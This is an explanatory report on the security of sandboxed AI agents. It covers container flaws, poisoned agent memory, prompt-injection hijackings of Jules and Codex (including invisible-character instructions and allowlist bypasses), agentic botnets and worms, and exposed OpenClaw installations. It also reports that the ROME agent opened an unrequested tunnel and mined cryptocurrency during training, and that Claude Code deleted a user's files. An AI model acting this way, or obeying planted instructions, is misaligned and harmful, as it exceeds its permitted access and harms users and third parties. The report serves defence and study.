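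### A container that made the host fetch files

NanoClaw, an open-source personal agent that runs in a container, had a similar weakness in how it sent attachments. The container puts a file in an outbox folder and writes a message that names it. A program on the host then collects the file.

In NanoClaw 1.2.0 and earlier, the host program trusted what the container wrote. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-7875 Detail* (2026), a hijacked container could make the host program read other files on the host by supplying names that led outside the outbox or by putting a symbolic link there. In some cases, the program's clean-up could also delete folders elsewhere. In SharedRoot, by contrast, the agent opened the Mac's files itself. To steal a file through NanoClaw, the attacker would presumably still have needed a way to receive the message.

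The security firm VulnCheck rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-7875 (GCVE-0-2026-7875)* (2026), an entry in a database run by Luxembourg's incident response centre, lists the flaw's exploitation status as proof of concept, meaning a demonstration exists. Another flaw of the same kind followed in June, and OSV's *CVE-2026-56692* (2026) rates it 6.8. The host checked that an attachment's name was safe but then followed the link behind that name when copying the file. NanoClaw's developers fixed this second flaw in version 2.1.17.

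### What survives when the machine is gone

Deleting a sandbox ends an attack only if nothing the attacker wrote carries over to the next sandbox. Many operators keep an agent's files on a persistent volume, which is storage they reattach after a shutdown. Without this volume, the agent would start each day without its tools, logins and unfinished work. The containers in which Anthropic's chat service runs code start empty each session, but Claude has no lasting workspace there.

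Restarting a machine is not the same as replacing it. In Docker's sandboxes, installed packages and other changes to the VM survive a restart.

| What survives | Why people keep it | What an attacker could leave in it |
|---|---|---|
| Home folder | Tools and personal settings | A command that runs whenever a command line opens |
| Browser profile | Logins | A malicious extension, or a login to the attacker's account |
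| Agent memory | Facts and preferences from earlier work | A false fact or a standing instruction |
| Instruction files | Rules for working on a project | A rule that the agent takes for the team's own |
| Scheduled tasks | Regular reports and checks | A task that contacts the attacker again |
| Saved machine image | Quick start-up | Any of the above, copied to every new machine |

Anthropic expects a growing risk from planted instructions that persist into later sessions, because agents keep more and more material between sessions. Its examples include product memory, CLAUDE.md instruction files, mounted workspaces and the folders where scheduled or long-running agents keep their state. It also expects that classifiers will increasingly have to check this material when a session starts.

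Poisoned memory can be hard to spot because it may contain no program. A virus scanner won't flag a note that a supplier's bank account has changed, for example. The agent may also trust the note more than the web page it came from, because the note no longer looks like a stranger's text. If the memory is stored on the vendor's servers, deleting the machine and its volume won't remove the note.

Criminals have reportedly begun to use agents' settings to keep their access. Terratauri's *The agent cannot guard itself* describes malware from April 2026 that spread through compromised SAP software packages and added a start-up hook to Claude Code's settings. The hook would run in every later session that loaded those settings. A hijacked agent could add the same hook if it can write to the settings file.

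Reinstalling a program may not remove harmful changes to its settings. Agentpedia's *Antigravity security guide* reports a test by the security firm Mindgard in which a malicious project got Antigravity to copy a harmful setting into a folder shared by all projects. The setting took effect at every launch. It remained after Antigravity was uninstalled and reinstalled because the folder was separate from the program. Harmful settings in an old home folder likewise carry over to a new VM when that folder is attached.

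### Text that crosses by copy and paste

Remote desktop and VM tools often synchronise the clipboard so a user can copy text on one machine and paste it on the other. This gives a hijacked machine a connection to the user's computer even when the two share no folders.

Suppose a user has the agent's VM open in one window and copies a bank password to use in a browser on the host. If the host shares its clipboard with the guest, a program in the guest can read the password even though the user never pasted it into the VM. Many password managers clear the clipboard after a short time, but a program that checks every second will normally read the password first.

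In the other direction, the guest can change what the user pastes on the host. For example, when the user copies a supplier's account number from an invoice in the VM, a program there can replace it with the attacker's before the user pastes it into a payment form on the host. Pasting into a command line can be worse, because a line break in the text may make the computer run it before the user has read it.

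Default clipboard sharing settings vary by product. Windows Sandbox, Microsoft's disposable desktop, shares the clipboard in both directions unless the user turns this off. VMware Workstation normally does the same once its guest tools are installed. VirtualBox leaves sharing off by default and lets the user enable each direction separately. Microsoft announced in 2025 that clipboard sharing would be off by default on newly created Windows 365 cloud PCs.

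An agent that works inside the VM rarely needs the shared clipboard, which mainly serves the person watching, so turning it off hardly affects the agent. A user who wants to copy results out can allow copying only from guest to host. This keeps passwords copied on the host out of the VM, but whatever is copied out of the VM still requires care.

### Resetting after a suspected hijacking

People often use "reset" for four separate actions, each of which leaves something behind:

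| Action | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the machine | Programs running in it and the attacker's connection to them | Separate volumes, saved images and copied credentials |
| Deleting its storage | Files and settings that the next machine would have loaded | Files already on the host, and memory held by the vendor |
| Checking returned files | Hidden commands and false data, if the reviewer notices them | Copies that somebody has already opened or sent on |
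| Revoking credentials | Further use of stolen keys and sessions | Changes the attacker has already made in the accounts |

A cautious order is as follows.

1. **Stop the machine** and pause any schedule that would start another one from the same storage. If someone needs to investigate, keep a copy of the disk but don't use it for work.
2. **Revoke the credentials** from a computer the agent has not used. This covers keys, tokens and website sessions, as well as any password the user copied while the clipboard was shared. Look for changes that would let the attacker back in, such as a mail-forwarding rule or a newly authorised app.
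3. **Delete the machine, then its storage.** These are often separate operations. Removing a Docker container leaves its named volumes in place, and deleting a machine on Amazon's EC2 normally removes the system disk but not extra disks attached to it.
4. **Clear what the vendor holds**, including the agent's memory, its scheduled tasks and the cookies in any hosted browser.
5. **Check the returned files** before opening the project in an editor, building it or acting on its figures.
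6. **Build a new machine** from an image that predates the hijacking, and only then issue new credentials. A new key placed on the old machine may go straight to the attacker.

The last step, restoring the machine, depends on knowing when the hijacking happened. Suppose a firm saves an image of its agent's machine at 02:00 every night. Planted text hijacks the agent on Monday at 14:00, and the firm finds out on Thursday at 10:00. The images from Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday may all contain the attacker's changes, so the firm has to go back to Monday's and loses more than three days of work on the machine. If it can't tell when the hijacking happened, it should start from the original installation.

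Checking files is much easier with a clean version for comparison. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* recommends saving one in Git before the agent starts. The firm should keep that version somewhere the agent can't write, because Git normally stores its history in the project folder, where a hijacked agent could alter it along with the files. The firm also needs to check Git hooks separately, since Git doesn't include them in its list of changes.

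Docker's *Workspace trust* advises treating files from a sandbox like a contribution from an untrusted stranger. Docker's sandboxes have a clone mode, in which the agent can read the host's copy of a project but makes its changes in a private copy. According to Docker, the changes reach the host only when the user fetches them or the agent's work is pushed. Git doesn't transfer hooks this way, but build files and editor tasks can still arrive with the rest of the code. The University of Cambridge's *Docker sandboxes for agentic AI* tells staff that a sandbox doesn't replace reviewing an agent's changes before merging them.

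For office work, the user can often skip most of the checking. Someone who asked for a summary of 200 documents needs only one text file back and can delete the other files in the sandbox without opening them.

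## Hijacked sandboxes used to attack others

An attacker who hijacks an agent can use its machine's processor and internet connection against strangers, even if the machine is fresh and has no keys, logins or shared folders. The machine's owner may lose nothing of value.

### Google's Jules under an attacker's control

Jules is Google's cloud coding agent. It plans a user's task and carries it out on a remote machine. Rehberger tested it in May 2025, a month after he began testing Devin. He planted instructions in a GitHub issue and asked Jules to explore the issue. According to Embrace The Red's *Jules Zombie Agent*, Jules put the malicious steps into its plan, downloaded a remote-control program and ran it. Rehberger could then operate the machine from his own server, as he had done with Anthropic's reference container in 2024.

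The user could object to the plan, but Jules approved it automatically if they didn't answer within a time limit, which was 20 seconds at first and 120 seconds when Rehberger last checked. Jules also proposed a plan only at the start of a session, and carried out later tasks in the same conversation without asking.

Reading the issue first might not have helped either, because instructions can be hidden in characters that don't show on the screen. Rehberger did this in Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*. Jules added a back door to the project's code and ran it, although it didn't always pick up invisible text.

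Jules could contact any address on the internet. The attack depended on this access, and most uses of the machine against third parties would too. Rehberger recommended turning off general internet access by default and letting users enable it when a task needs it, as OpenAI had done for Codex.

A list of approved sites can still let a hijacked sandbox reach an attacker's server. In Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent*, Rehberger hosted his test server in Microsoft's Azure cloud under an address ending in azure.com, presumably because Codex's list covered such addresses. Any Azure customer can get one. Blocking web traffic may not be enough either, since an attacker can also send commands through DNS, as in AgentCore's sandbox mode.

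Rehberger reported the Jules attack to Google on 1 June 2025. Google classed it as an abuse risk a few days later and closed the ticket on 13 June, saying its team was already tracking the issue. It didn't answer his questions about the timing of a fix.

### What an empty machine offers

| Resource | What an attacker can do with it | What limits its value |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Mine cryptocurrency or guess passwords | Modest processors and short sessions |
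| Bandwidth | Flood a website with traffic or copy its contents in bulk | Traffic caps |
| Network address | Hide behind a well-known provider | Many websites distrust addresses in data centres |
| Paid model access | Run AI tasks at the owner's expense or sell the access | Spending limits |
| Place in a company network | Reach servers that are closed to the internet | Absent unless the company has connected the machine |

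Techzine reported in January 2026 that a marketplace called silver.inc was selling stolen model access at 40–60% below the normal rate, while the organisations it was stolen from paid full price. A credential broker protects the key, but an attacker could still use the model while the agent is hijacked.

An attacker may not need to control the machine. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) tested whether outsiders could get an agent to use its resources on their tasks just by asking. The researchers deployed their own agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and in group chats on the workplace app Lark.

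A hijacked sandbox's network address may be less useful to an attacker than it seems, because a website that expects its customers to connect from homes and offices can block a cloud provider's addresses. But a site that admits OpenAI's hosted browser based on its signature would also admit a hijacked one.

### Mining during the training of ROME

An agent can misuse its machine in these ways without an attacker. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how researchers affiliated with Alibaba trained an agent model called ROME using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training favours the attempts that succeed. ROME ran its code in sandboxes on Alibaba's cloud.

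The cloud's firewall reported a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach resources on the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a break-in or a misconfigured network. But the alerts kept returning at irregular intervals, so they compared the alert times with their training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs contained the actions that had caused it.

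In one case, the agent opened a tunnel from a cloud machine to an outside address. Such a tunnel lets someone outside operate a machine that refuses incoming connections, because the machine makes the connection itself. The agent also diverted graphics processors from training to mining. The agent's tasks neither included nor required a tunnel or mining.

The researchers interpret this behaviour as a side effect of training an agent to use tools freely, and they found no hijacking. To a third party, though, an attack from such a machine would look the same whether or not a criminal had directed it. The training curves had given no warning, and the first sign of trouble came from the firewall, which was outside the sandboxes.

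In July 2026, OpenAI models breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, according to *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026). The models were under evaluation with their safety classifiers turned off.

### What researchers have demonstrated

A botnet is a group of hijacked machines that one attacker controls. To build one from agents' machines, an attacker would have to hijack many agents without targeting each one individually. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a way to do this in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*.

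When a user asks for a popular project by name, the model may guess the wrong address for it. Different models often make the same wrong guess. An attacker who has registered that address can plant instructions there and wait for agents to fetch them, without needing to know who the users are.

The researchers tried this on nine products and got their own code to run in all of them, but they did not build a botnet. Among coding tools, the rate ranged from 20% of attempts with Gemini CLI to 65% with Windsurf. Among general assistants, it was 40–100% for OpenClaw, depending on the model, and 100% for ZeroClaw and NanoClaw. Each figure comes from only 10 or 20 attempts. The rates apply only after a user has asked for one of the affected projects or add-ons, so they don't measure how many agents an attacker could hijack in a day.

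*Agentic ProbLLMs* (Rehberger, 2025), a set of conference slides, presents AgentHopper, a proof-of-concept program that carries planted instructions from one code project to the next. When a developer asks an agent to examine an infected project, the agent runs the program, which copies itself into the developer's other projects. Other people then download the infected projects. Rehberger added an approval step before each copy and limited the program to demonstration projects.

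In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) studied a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that used an AI model to choose how to attack each machine. They released it on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines in 15 runs of seven days each. On average, the worm copied itself to 20.4 machines, or 61.8% of the network.

The worm used a freely available model small enough to run on one graphics processor. In principle it can run that model on the computers it takes over, so its operator needs no account with an AI company. In the main runs, the researchers ran the model on a shared pool of processors to save hardware. In a separate test, the worm succeeded in taking over processors in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%).

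The worm was tested on an easy target, a network where every machine had at least one known weakness and none ran antivirus software, an active firewall or other security monitoring. A well-maintained company network would probably slow it a great deal, but the study didn't measure by how much. The study also didn't begin with a hijacked agent. Still, a sandbox with a graphics processor and a route to other computers could be useful to such a worm even if it holds no data.

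### What attackers have done

Attackers are already using other people's AI systems for mining and for attacks, but the recorded cases mostly involve servers that companies left open to the internet. Microsoft (2026) described three in August:

- **LiteLLM**, a gateway between a company's programs and AI providers. The attackers stole keys, read the gateway's database and prepared the server for mining. They also removed settings that would have started rival miners.
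- **Kestra**, a program that automates workflows. The attackers installed a miner. They also reached the Docker socket and used it to read the settings of neighbouring containers.
- **RAGFlow**, a program for searching documents. The attackers arranged to copy any model key that its owner entered later, but Microsoft found no mining.

Microsoft attributes all three break-ins to the exposed software, not to prompt injection. The servers also held valuable secrets, so mining was only part of what the attackers gained.

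The clearest case of harm aimed at a third party appears in *Proof Over Prediction*, which describes decoy AI servers that the security firm Zenity set up around the world. The decoys recorded nearly 10,000 attack attempts. One attacker used a decoy to run Strix, an AI agent for security testing, against a real French online shop. The attacker told the agent to continue for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission, and retries suggested that a person was directing it. Zenity does not say whether the attack succeeded. Another group ran five AI agents through a decoy after using up its own paid credits.

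In October 2026 the security company Symantec reported an agent that attackers had built to take over exposed AI models and use them to attack others. The agent uses the models to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency, according to *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026). Its makers designed it to carry out a whole attack without human help, according to *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026).

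Criminals have also tried prompt injection in real attacks. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* lists attempts against the security company's own decoys. These attempts don't show that criminals have taken over any machines this way.

The closest thing to a reported botnet is described in DataDome's *How Threat Actors Turned OpenClaw Into a Scraping Botnet*. DataDome, which sells protection against automated traffic, searched the internet for servers running OpenClaw and looked for their addresses in its customers' traffic. It found bulk copying of prices and product listings, attempts to take over accounts, and payment fraud. About half of all requests probed for security weaknesses.

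DataDome concludes that attackers had hijacked these servers, but it doesn't say how many, and its method doesn't clearly distinguish hijacked servers from ones the attackers rented. DataDome notes that an OpenClaw server is cheap to set up and therefore attractive as disposable equipment. Many of the addresses were already in databases of known threats, which fits either explanation.

Trend Micro documented a Russian-speaking criminal who used an AI agent, Gemini CLI, to manage a small botnet in March and April 2026. The agent was the attacker's tool rather than one of the hijacked systems.

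As of early December 2026, no botnet of agents' sandboxes has been documented. There is also no well-documented case of sandboxes hijacked by prompt injection being used to send spam or launch a denial-of-service attack, which floods a site with traffic until it stops responding. Such abuse could have gone unnoticed, because a victim sees only the provider's address and the session may have ended long before anyone investigates.

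### How session length limits a botnet

The size of a botnet depends on how many machines the attacker hijacks and how long each stays under control. Once the numbers have settled, the average is:

machines under control at once = hijackings per day × days each machine lasts

Suppose an attacker hijacks 2,000 agents a day, spread evenly over the day. If each session lasts another 30 minutes, which is 1/48 of a day, the attacker controls 2,000 ÷ 48, or about 42 machines at any moment. If the machines last 30 days instead, the number under the attacker's control grows to 60,000 over the first 30 days.

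The same calculation works for the session limits in Amazon's AgentCore, assuming that each hijacking happens at the start of a session:

| Time under control | Machines at once |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes, the default for Code Interpreter | 21 |
| 30 minutes | 42 |
| 8 hours, the longest session in a microVM | 667 |
| 14 days, the limit for the Instances option | 28,000 |
| 30 days | 60,000 |

How long machines stay hijacked matters most for attacks that need many of them at the same time. If sessions are short and each machine can send 100 megabits a second, 42 machines can send 4.2 gigabits a second, which could overwhelm a small website. If machines stay hijacked for a month, 60,000 of them can send 6,000 gigabits a second. Capping each machine at 5 megabits a second would reduce these totals to 0.21 and 300 gigabits a second. A cap therefore still helps when sessions are short, but it can't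 make up for machines staying hijacked for a month.

Short sessions do less to stop work that an attacker can divide into small pieces. The 2,000 half-hour sessions still provide 1,000 hours of computing a day, enough to search many websites for weaknesses or send a lot of spam. They are less suited to mining, because the attacker has to install the miner on every new machine first.

If the attacker leaves a start-up command on a persistent volume, each new machine that uses the volume may join the botnet. The risk then lasts as long as the volume stays infected.

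Finding 2,000 agents a day would itself be hard. Spira and colleagues got one version of Cursor to run their code in 25% of attempts. At that rate, an attacker would need 8,000 users a day to ask for the right project. An attacker with several popular projects might get that many, but nobody has demonstrated this.

### Who can notice the attack

Companies using Cowork found that security software on the host can't monitor activity inside a VM, because the whole VM appears as a single hypervisor process. In response, Anthropic let administrators retrieve event logs, which it admits is not the same as live monitoring. An attack that lasts half an hour may be over before anyone reads the logs.

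With a cloud agent such as Jules, the user's company has no access to the host. After testing Devin, Codex and Jules, Rehberger argued that companies need a way to put monitoring tools on the machines these agents run on. Such tools would help against ordinary malware, but an attacker who gains administrator rights there may be able to turn them off.

The provider is better placed to detect misuse because it controls the network and hardware outside the sandbox. It can notice connections to mining services, attempts to contact thousands of addresses, or a processor running at full load for hours. None of these is proof by itself. A legitimate coding agent may keep a processor busy while building a large program, and encryption hides the contents of most traffic. The provider can still see the destination and amount of traffic, which were enough for Alibaba's firewall to flag ROME.

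Providers can also act without being sure whether the model, its user or an outsider started the attack. They can cap each machine's traffic, limit how many new addresses it contacts in a minute, and block the connections used for sending mail. If the problem continues, they can end the session or suspend the account. Suspension stops the attack but also shuts down all the customer's agents, and the customer may be a victim too, so ending the one session is usually the fairer first step.

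A company that supplies the model has a similar power. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a lasting botnet within six to twelve months. Several security specialists told Sabin they doubted this. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, pointed out that such a swarm needs models and computing power. The supplier of a commercial model can monitor its use and cut it off, while an attacker who runs an open model has to pay for the computing.

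Lee's argument applies well to a botnet that depends on the victims' accounts with OpenAI or Anthropic. It is weaker against the worm that Guan and colleagues built, because that worm can use stolen processors instead of paid ones. Cutting off the model also doesn't stop an ordinary remote-control program once an attacker has installed one, as Rehberger did on Jules's machine. Only the machine's provider or owner can stop it.

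### Who should prevent it

Suppose a hijacked cloud agent attacks an online shop. The shop's logs contain the provider's IP address, so the shop complains to the provider. If the provider has kept the records, it can match the address and time to a customer's session. The customer may know nothing about the attack and may have lost nothing.

Customers have little incentive to prevent these attacks, because an allowlist takes time to set up and sometimes interrupts the agent's work, while most of the benefit goes to strangers. A customer on a fixed monthly price may not even pay for the stolen computing. Providers are better placed to choose restrictive defaults, since they receive the complaints, pay for the traffic and can spread the work over all their customers. Jules's provider instead gave it unrestricted internet access.

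Customers are still responsible for what they change. A customer who opens network access to install something and leaves it open has removed a protection that other people relied on. So has a company that connects an agent's machine to its internal network, where the people put at risk may be another department or a customer whose records are on a neighbouring server.

When people run the sandbox on their own computer, the agent connects to the internet without going through a cloud provider. An attack from a container at home normally uses the household's internet connection and shows the household's IP address as its source. Complaints then go to the household's internet provider, which may know nothing about agents and can do little except warn the household or cut it off.

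## OpenClaw and desktop agents: why people ran them on their own computers

OpenClaw, probably the best-known agent that people run on their own machines, doesn't use a sandbox unless its owner turns one on. It is an open-source personal assistant that takes requests through WhatsApp, Telegram or another chat app. A program called the Gateway runs continuously on a computer the owner chooses. It sends each request to an AI model and carries out the actions in the model's response, such as running commands, editing files, browsing websites and sending email.

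The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger began OpenClaw as a weekend project, and its GitHub repository dates from 24 November 2025. By 30 January 2026, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms, it had 117,532 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow. According to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, Steinberger first called it Clawdbot, renamed it Moltbot on 27 January after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and settled on OpenClaw by the end of that week.

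### Where the installer puts the agent

When an owner runs the installer, it sets up OpenClaw on that same computer. According to a copy of OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* (2026) from 31 January, the agent's tools ran directly on the host unless the owner chose to run them in Docker containers. A later version of *Sandboxing* describes the sandbox as off by default. Turning it on moves the tools into a container but leaves the Gateway on the host.

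By default, OpenClaw also runs commands on the host without asking for approval. OpenClaw's developers call this "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself" in their security guide (as of May 2026), because they assume the agent serves one trusted person. The guide also lists where OpenClaw keeps its WhatsApp login, model accounts and conversation transcripts. These are all files in the owner's home folder, where any program running under the owner's user account can normally read them.

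The set-up later became quicker. A November 2026 copy of OpenClaw's *Onboarding (CLI)* describes a Quick start option that gives the agent full access. The owner sees a one-line pointer to the security guide, and choosing Quick start counts as acknowledging the risks. The program then looks for AI accounts already logged in on the computer and offers to keep OpenClaw running in the background, with "yes" as the suggested answer. Only owners who choose Custom setup see the full security note and are asked how much access to give.

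OpenClaw's *Security* nevertheless describes the defaults as "conservative", which is fair when it comes to who can talk to the agent. The Gateway normally accepts connections only from the same computer, and on most chat apps a stranger who messages the agent gets a pairing code instead of an answer. But these measures don't stop instructions planted in a web page or email that the owner asks the agent to read, as the guide acknowledges. If the agent follows those instructions, it can use all the access the owner gave it.

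### Installations open to the internet

Some owners wanted to use OpenClaw's control panel from anywhere, so they opened it to the internet. Companies that scan the internet soon began counting these installations. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, describes daily scans by the security company Bitsight. SecurityScorecard's two higher counts appeared in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* and Constantinescu's (2026) *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*.

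| Company | Date in 2026 | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | Pages in its scan data with the control panel's title | 21,639 |
| Bitsight | 27 January to 8 February | Distinct installations found on OpenClaw's usual port over 13 daily scans | More than 30,000 |
| SecurityScorecard | February | Internet-facing installations, at 28,663 addresses | 40,214 |
| SecurityScorecard | By 12 February | Internet-facing installations | More than 135,000 |

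The companies counted in different ways, so the table is a poor measure of how fast installations grew. Censys' own counts are a better measure, and they rose from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week.

An exposed installation has not necessarily been hijacked. Most of the ones Censys found still required a token, although Cruz discovered that OpenClaw would accept the single letter "a" as one. SecurityScorecard classed 63% of the installations it observed as vulnerable and linked 549 to earlier breaches, but those links don't show that OpenClaw caused the breaches.

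These figures also provide little information about people who ran OpenClaw on their own computers. Cruz found that rented cloud servers were the most common case, and a home installation with default settings doesn't appear in a scan. Many of the owners in these counts had probably kept the agent off their laptops, as security companies advise, but then exposed it in another way. A scan of the control panel also can't show whether the agent's tools run in a sandbox.

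### What thieves took

In February 2026 the security firm Hudson Rock reported that an infostealer, malware that collects passwords and other secrets, had copied a victim's OpenClaw files. The stolen data included the Gateway's token, the keys that identify the owner's device, and the files that hold the agent's instructions and memories, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infostealer Targets OpenClaw to Loot Victim’s Digital Life*. The Hacker News (2026) reported that a thief with the token could connect to the agent remotely if its port was open.

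Hudson Rock thinks the malware was looking for ordinary secrets and picked up the OpenClaw files by chance, so the case isn't a hijacking through planted text. Turning on OpenClaw's sandbox probably wouldn't have helped, because the Gateway's files stay on the host.

Criminals also published malicious skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry for such add-ons. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* reports that the researcher Paul McCarty found 386 of them in early February. They were disguised as cryptocurrency trading tools and got users to run commands that installed infostealers on Macs and Windows computers. Unit 42 cites Koi Security's count of 341 and Bitdefender's estimate that about 17% of the skills it analysed were malicious.

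The damage a malicious skill does depends on what else is on the machine. An infostealer on a server that runs only OpenClaw finds the agent's own keys and files, but on a computer that somebody uses every day, it may also find saved browser passwords and the keys to a cryptocurrency wallet.

### Advice that few assistants could follow

In an early post that Cruz quotes, Steinberger warned, "Most non-techies should not install this." The developers recommend in their guide that users run sensitive tools in a sandbox and keep secrets out of files the agent can read. They also suggest having a separate agent with no tools summarise untrusted pages for the main agent.

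Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (19 February 2026) is stricter and considers OpenClaw unsuitable for an ordinary personal or work computer. It advises anyone who must try it to use a dedicated VM or a separate device, create accounts just for the agent, give it only non-sensitive data and expect to rebuild the machine regularly. NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* also recommends an isolated system and accounts other than the owner's main ones. Sophos' *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* calls OpenClaw a research project that people can run safely only in a disposable sandbox without sensitive data. IMDA, Singapore's technology and media regulator, is more encouraging and offers practices for responsible experiments, but it also warns that OpenClaw has limited built-in security controls.

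An assistant set up according to the strictest of this advice can't answer its owner's email or reorganise their calendar, which are two of the main reasons people install one.

### Why people skipped isolation

It is unclear how many people ran desktop agents on their own computers. In *The Risks of Unprotected Agents and How to Mitigate Them*, van den Hoven (2026) writes that "serious users" of coding agents now run them without approval requests by default. He gives no figure, and people can turn off approvals inside a sandbox too. Their reasons for running agents on their own computers are also partly inferred from how the products work and what researchers noticed.

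Usefulness is the most persuasive reason. Cruz observes that OpenClaw with only a model attached differs little from an ordinary chatbot, and it needs access to accounts to do more. That need better explains why people handed over their logins than why they ran the agent on their own computer, since OpenClaw can reach Gmail or GitHub just as well from a rented server. Moving it there would keep the laptop's files out of a hijacked agent's reach without giving up any task that uses only online accounts, though it wouldn't protect the accounts.

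Some tasks need local apps and files. Anthropic first ran Claude Cowork's local MCP servers, which connect Claude to other programs, inside the VM. It then moved them to the host, partly because some had to work with databases and other programs there. As a compromise, OpenClaw lets the owner run the Gateway on a server and pair a Mac with it for jobs that need the Mac. OpenClaw's developers describe this as "remote code execution on the Mac". If the owner keeps the default permissions, an attacker who hijacks the agent on the server can run commands on the Mac too.

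There is good evidence that containers are **hard to set up**. OpenClaw takes two to five minutes to install and a few more to configure, according to its *FAQ*. To use the standard sandbox, the owner also has to install Docker and build an image. That image lacks Node, a program some skills need, and has no network connection, so installing Node from inside it fails until the owner changes several settings. Docker's engineers had to write a short program to let OpenClaw reach a model on the host from inside one of Docker's sandboxes. Isolation can take less work, though. For Claude Code, Anthropic rates the set-up effort as minimal for the built-in sandbox on a Mac and medium for a development container.

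Memory and cost can matter for a full desktop VM. Cowork's VM had 4 GB of memory, half of what a small laptop has, and Pluto Security found that its system disk took up 10 GB. Cost is a weak reason for putting OpenClaw on one's main computer, because OpenClaw needs only 1 GB of memory and runs on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Cruz also mentions rented servers at $5. Using a computer one already owns saves more money for someone who also wants to run the AI model at home, since that takes a much more powerful machine.

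Defaults are probably a large part of why people ran OpenClaw on their own computers. OpenClaw's own documents confirm that an owner who accepted every suggestion got an agent on the host with no sandbox. Owners had to know about the sandbox to look for it. Cruz says most users click through the installer without fully understanding what they are configuring, though this is a researcher's impression and not a measurement. A writer at Dell reports that newcomers often ask whether they can use the computer they already have, and that the answer is often yes. For cloud-based tools, that answer is correct about the hardware but leaves out security.

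The reason with the least evidence is that people **doubted anyone would target them**. Cruz imagines a user thinking that the internet is too large for anyone to notice one assistant, but didn't survey users. The belief would be mistaken, since researchers Cruz quotes put a decoy on OpenClaw's usual port and received the first probes within minutes. Users could also be harmed without being targeted. The infostealer that took the OpenClaw files apparently wasn't searching for them, and anybody could install the malicious skills. Files can also be lost without an attacker. Van den Hoven describes a case in which Claude Code, asked to clean up some software packages, deleted a user's desktop, documents and keychain.

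### Anthropic's agent on the real desktop

Anthropic also gave its agent access to the user's real desktop, outside Cowork's VM. Pluto Security quotes Anthropic's warning that Claude interacts with "your actual desktop and apps, rather than an isolated sandbox".

The reason is much the same as for OpenClaw. A user who wants Claude to work in a program on the Mac can't use a VM that doesn't contain that program. The optional Chrome extension put Claude's tabs in a separate group, but Pluto found that the separation was only visual, because those tabs shared the user's cookies. Chrome's traffic also bypassed the network filter Anthropic had built for the VM.

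Anthropic advises developers to run computer-use agents on a dedicated machine, away from sensitive data. By default, Cowork users who turned on desktop control had neither protection. Anthropic disclosed this, and it could add safeguards that a developer starting from scratch wouldn't have. For example, when a user sent a task from a phone, permission to control the desktop expired after 30 minutes. But that is enough time for an agent to read a mailbox, and the difference between Anthropic's advice to developers and its advice to Cowork users suggests that it, too, found isolation hard to combine with what people wanted from the product.

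An attacker who hijacked Claude while it was operating the desktop wouldn't have needed a flaw like SharedRoot to reach the user's open programs.

### Whether approval can replace isolation

A user who runs an agent on the real desktop may hope to catch an attack by having to approve each action. Anthropic observed that Claude Code's users paid less attention as approval requests accumulated. That is better evidence of the risk than the finding that they approved about 93% of requests, because most requests are harmless and a careful person would approve most of them too. Anthropic hasn't published how often people approve harmful requests.

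Claude Code's requests for approval fell by 84% after Anthropic added an operating-system sandbox, because Claude then asks only when it needs to go beyond the sandbox's limits. If an agent would otherwise ask 50 times a day and a careful user spends 20 seconds on each request, checking them takes nearly 17 minutes. With the sandbox, eight requests remain, which take less than three minutes. The user is more likely to stay attentive, although Anthropic doesn't report whether people made better decisions.

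Experienced users of Claude Code let it proceed automatically about twice as often as new users. They also interrupted it more often, which suggests that they watched its overall direction instead of checking each step. This can work when a task goes wrong slowly, but an agent can send out a password file before anyone interrupts it.

Approval is harder still on a phone. When Pluto Security sent Cowork a task from a phone, Claude asked for access to a folder five times in one session. The phone showed the folder's name but little about what Claude planned to do there. Claude Code's auto mode reduces the tedium by replacing the person with a classifier, but Anthropic says it stops about 83% of overeager actions, so roughly one in six gets through.

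Approval therefore can't replace isolation. It depends on someone recognising a bad action in advance, and in Anthropic's phishing exercise the employee had pasted in the harmful instructions personally. A sandbox limits what happens after a wrong decision. The two work well together because the sandbox makes most routine approval requests unnecessary, so a person only has to judge the few that matter. With its default settings, OpenClaw ran without a sandbox or approval requests.

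### A separate computer

Many people bought a Mac mini, Apple's small desktop computer, to run OpenClaw. TechRadar's *Best hardware options for deploying OpenClaw* calls it OpenClaw's "unofficial reference hardware" and says the M4 model sold out at several shops. People chose it partly for safety, but also because it can stay on all day for $1–2 a month in electricity and its design suits running AI models at home.

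Running the agent on a separate computer isolates the laptop's files from it. If a hijacked agent deletes everything it can reach, the laptop's disk survives. The two machines don't share a kernel or hypervisor, so the agent can't use a flaw in one to reach the laptop.

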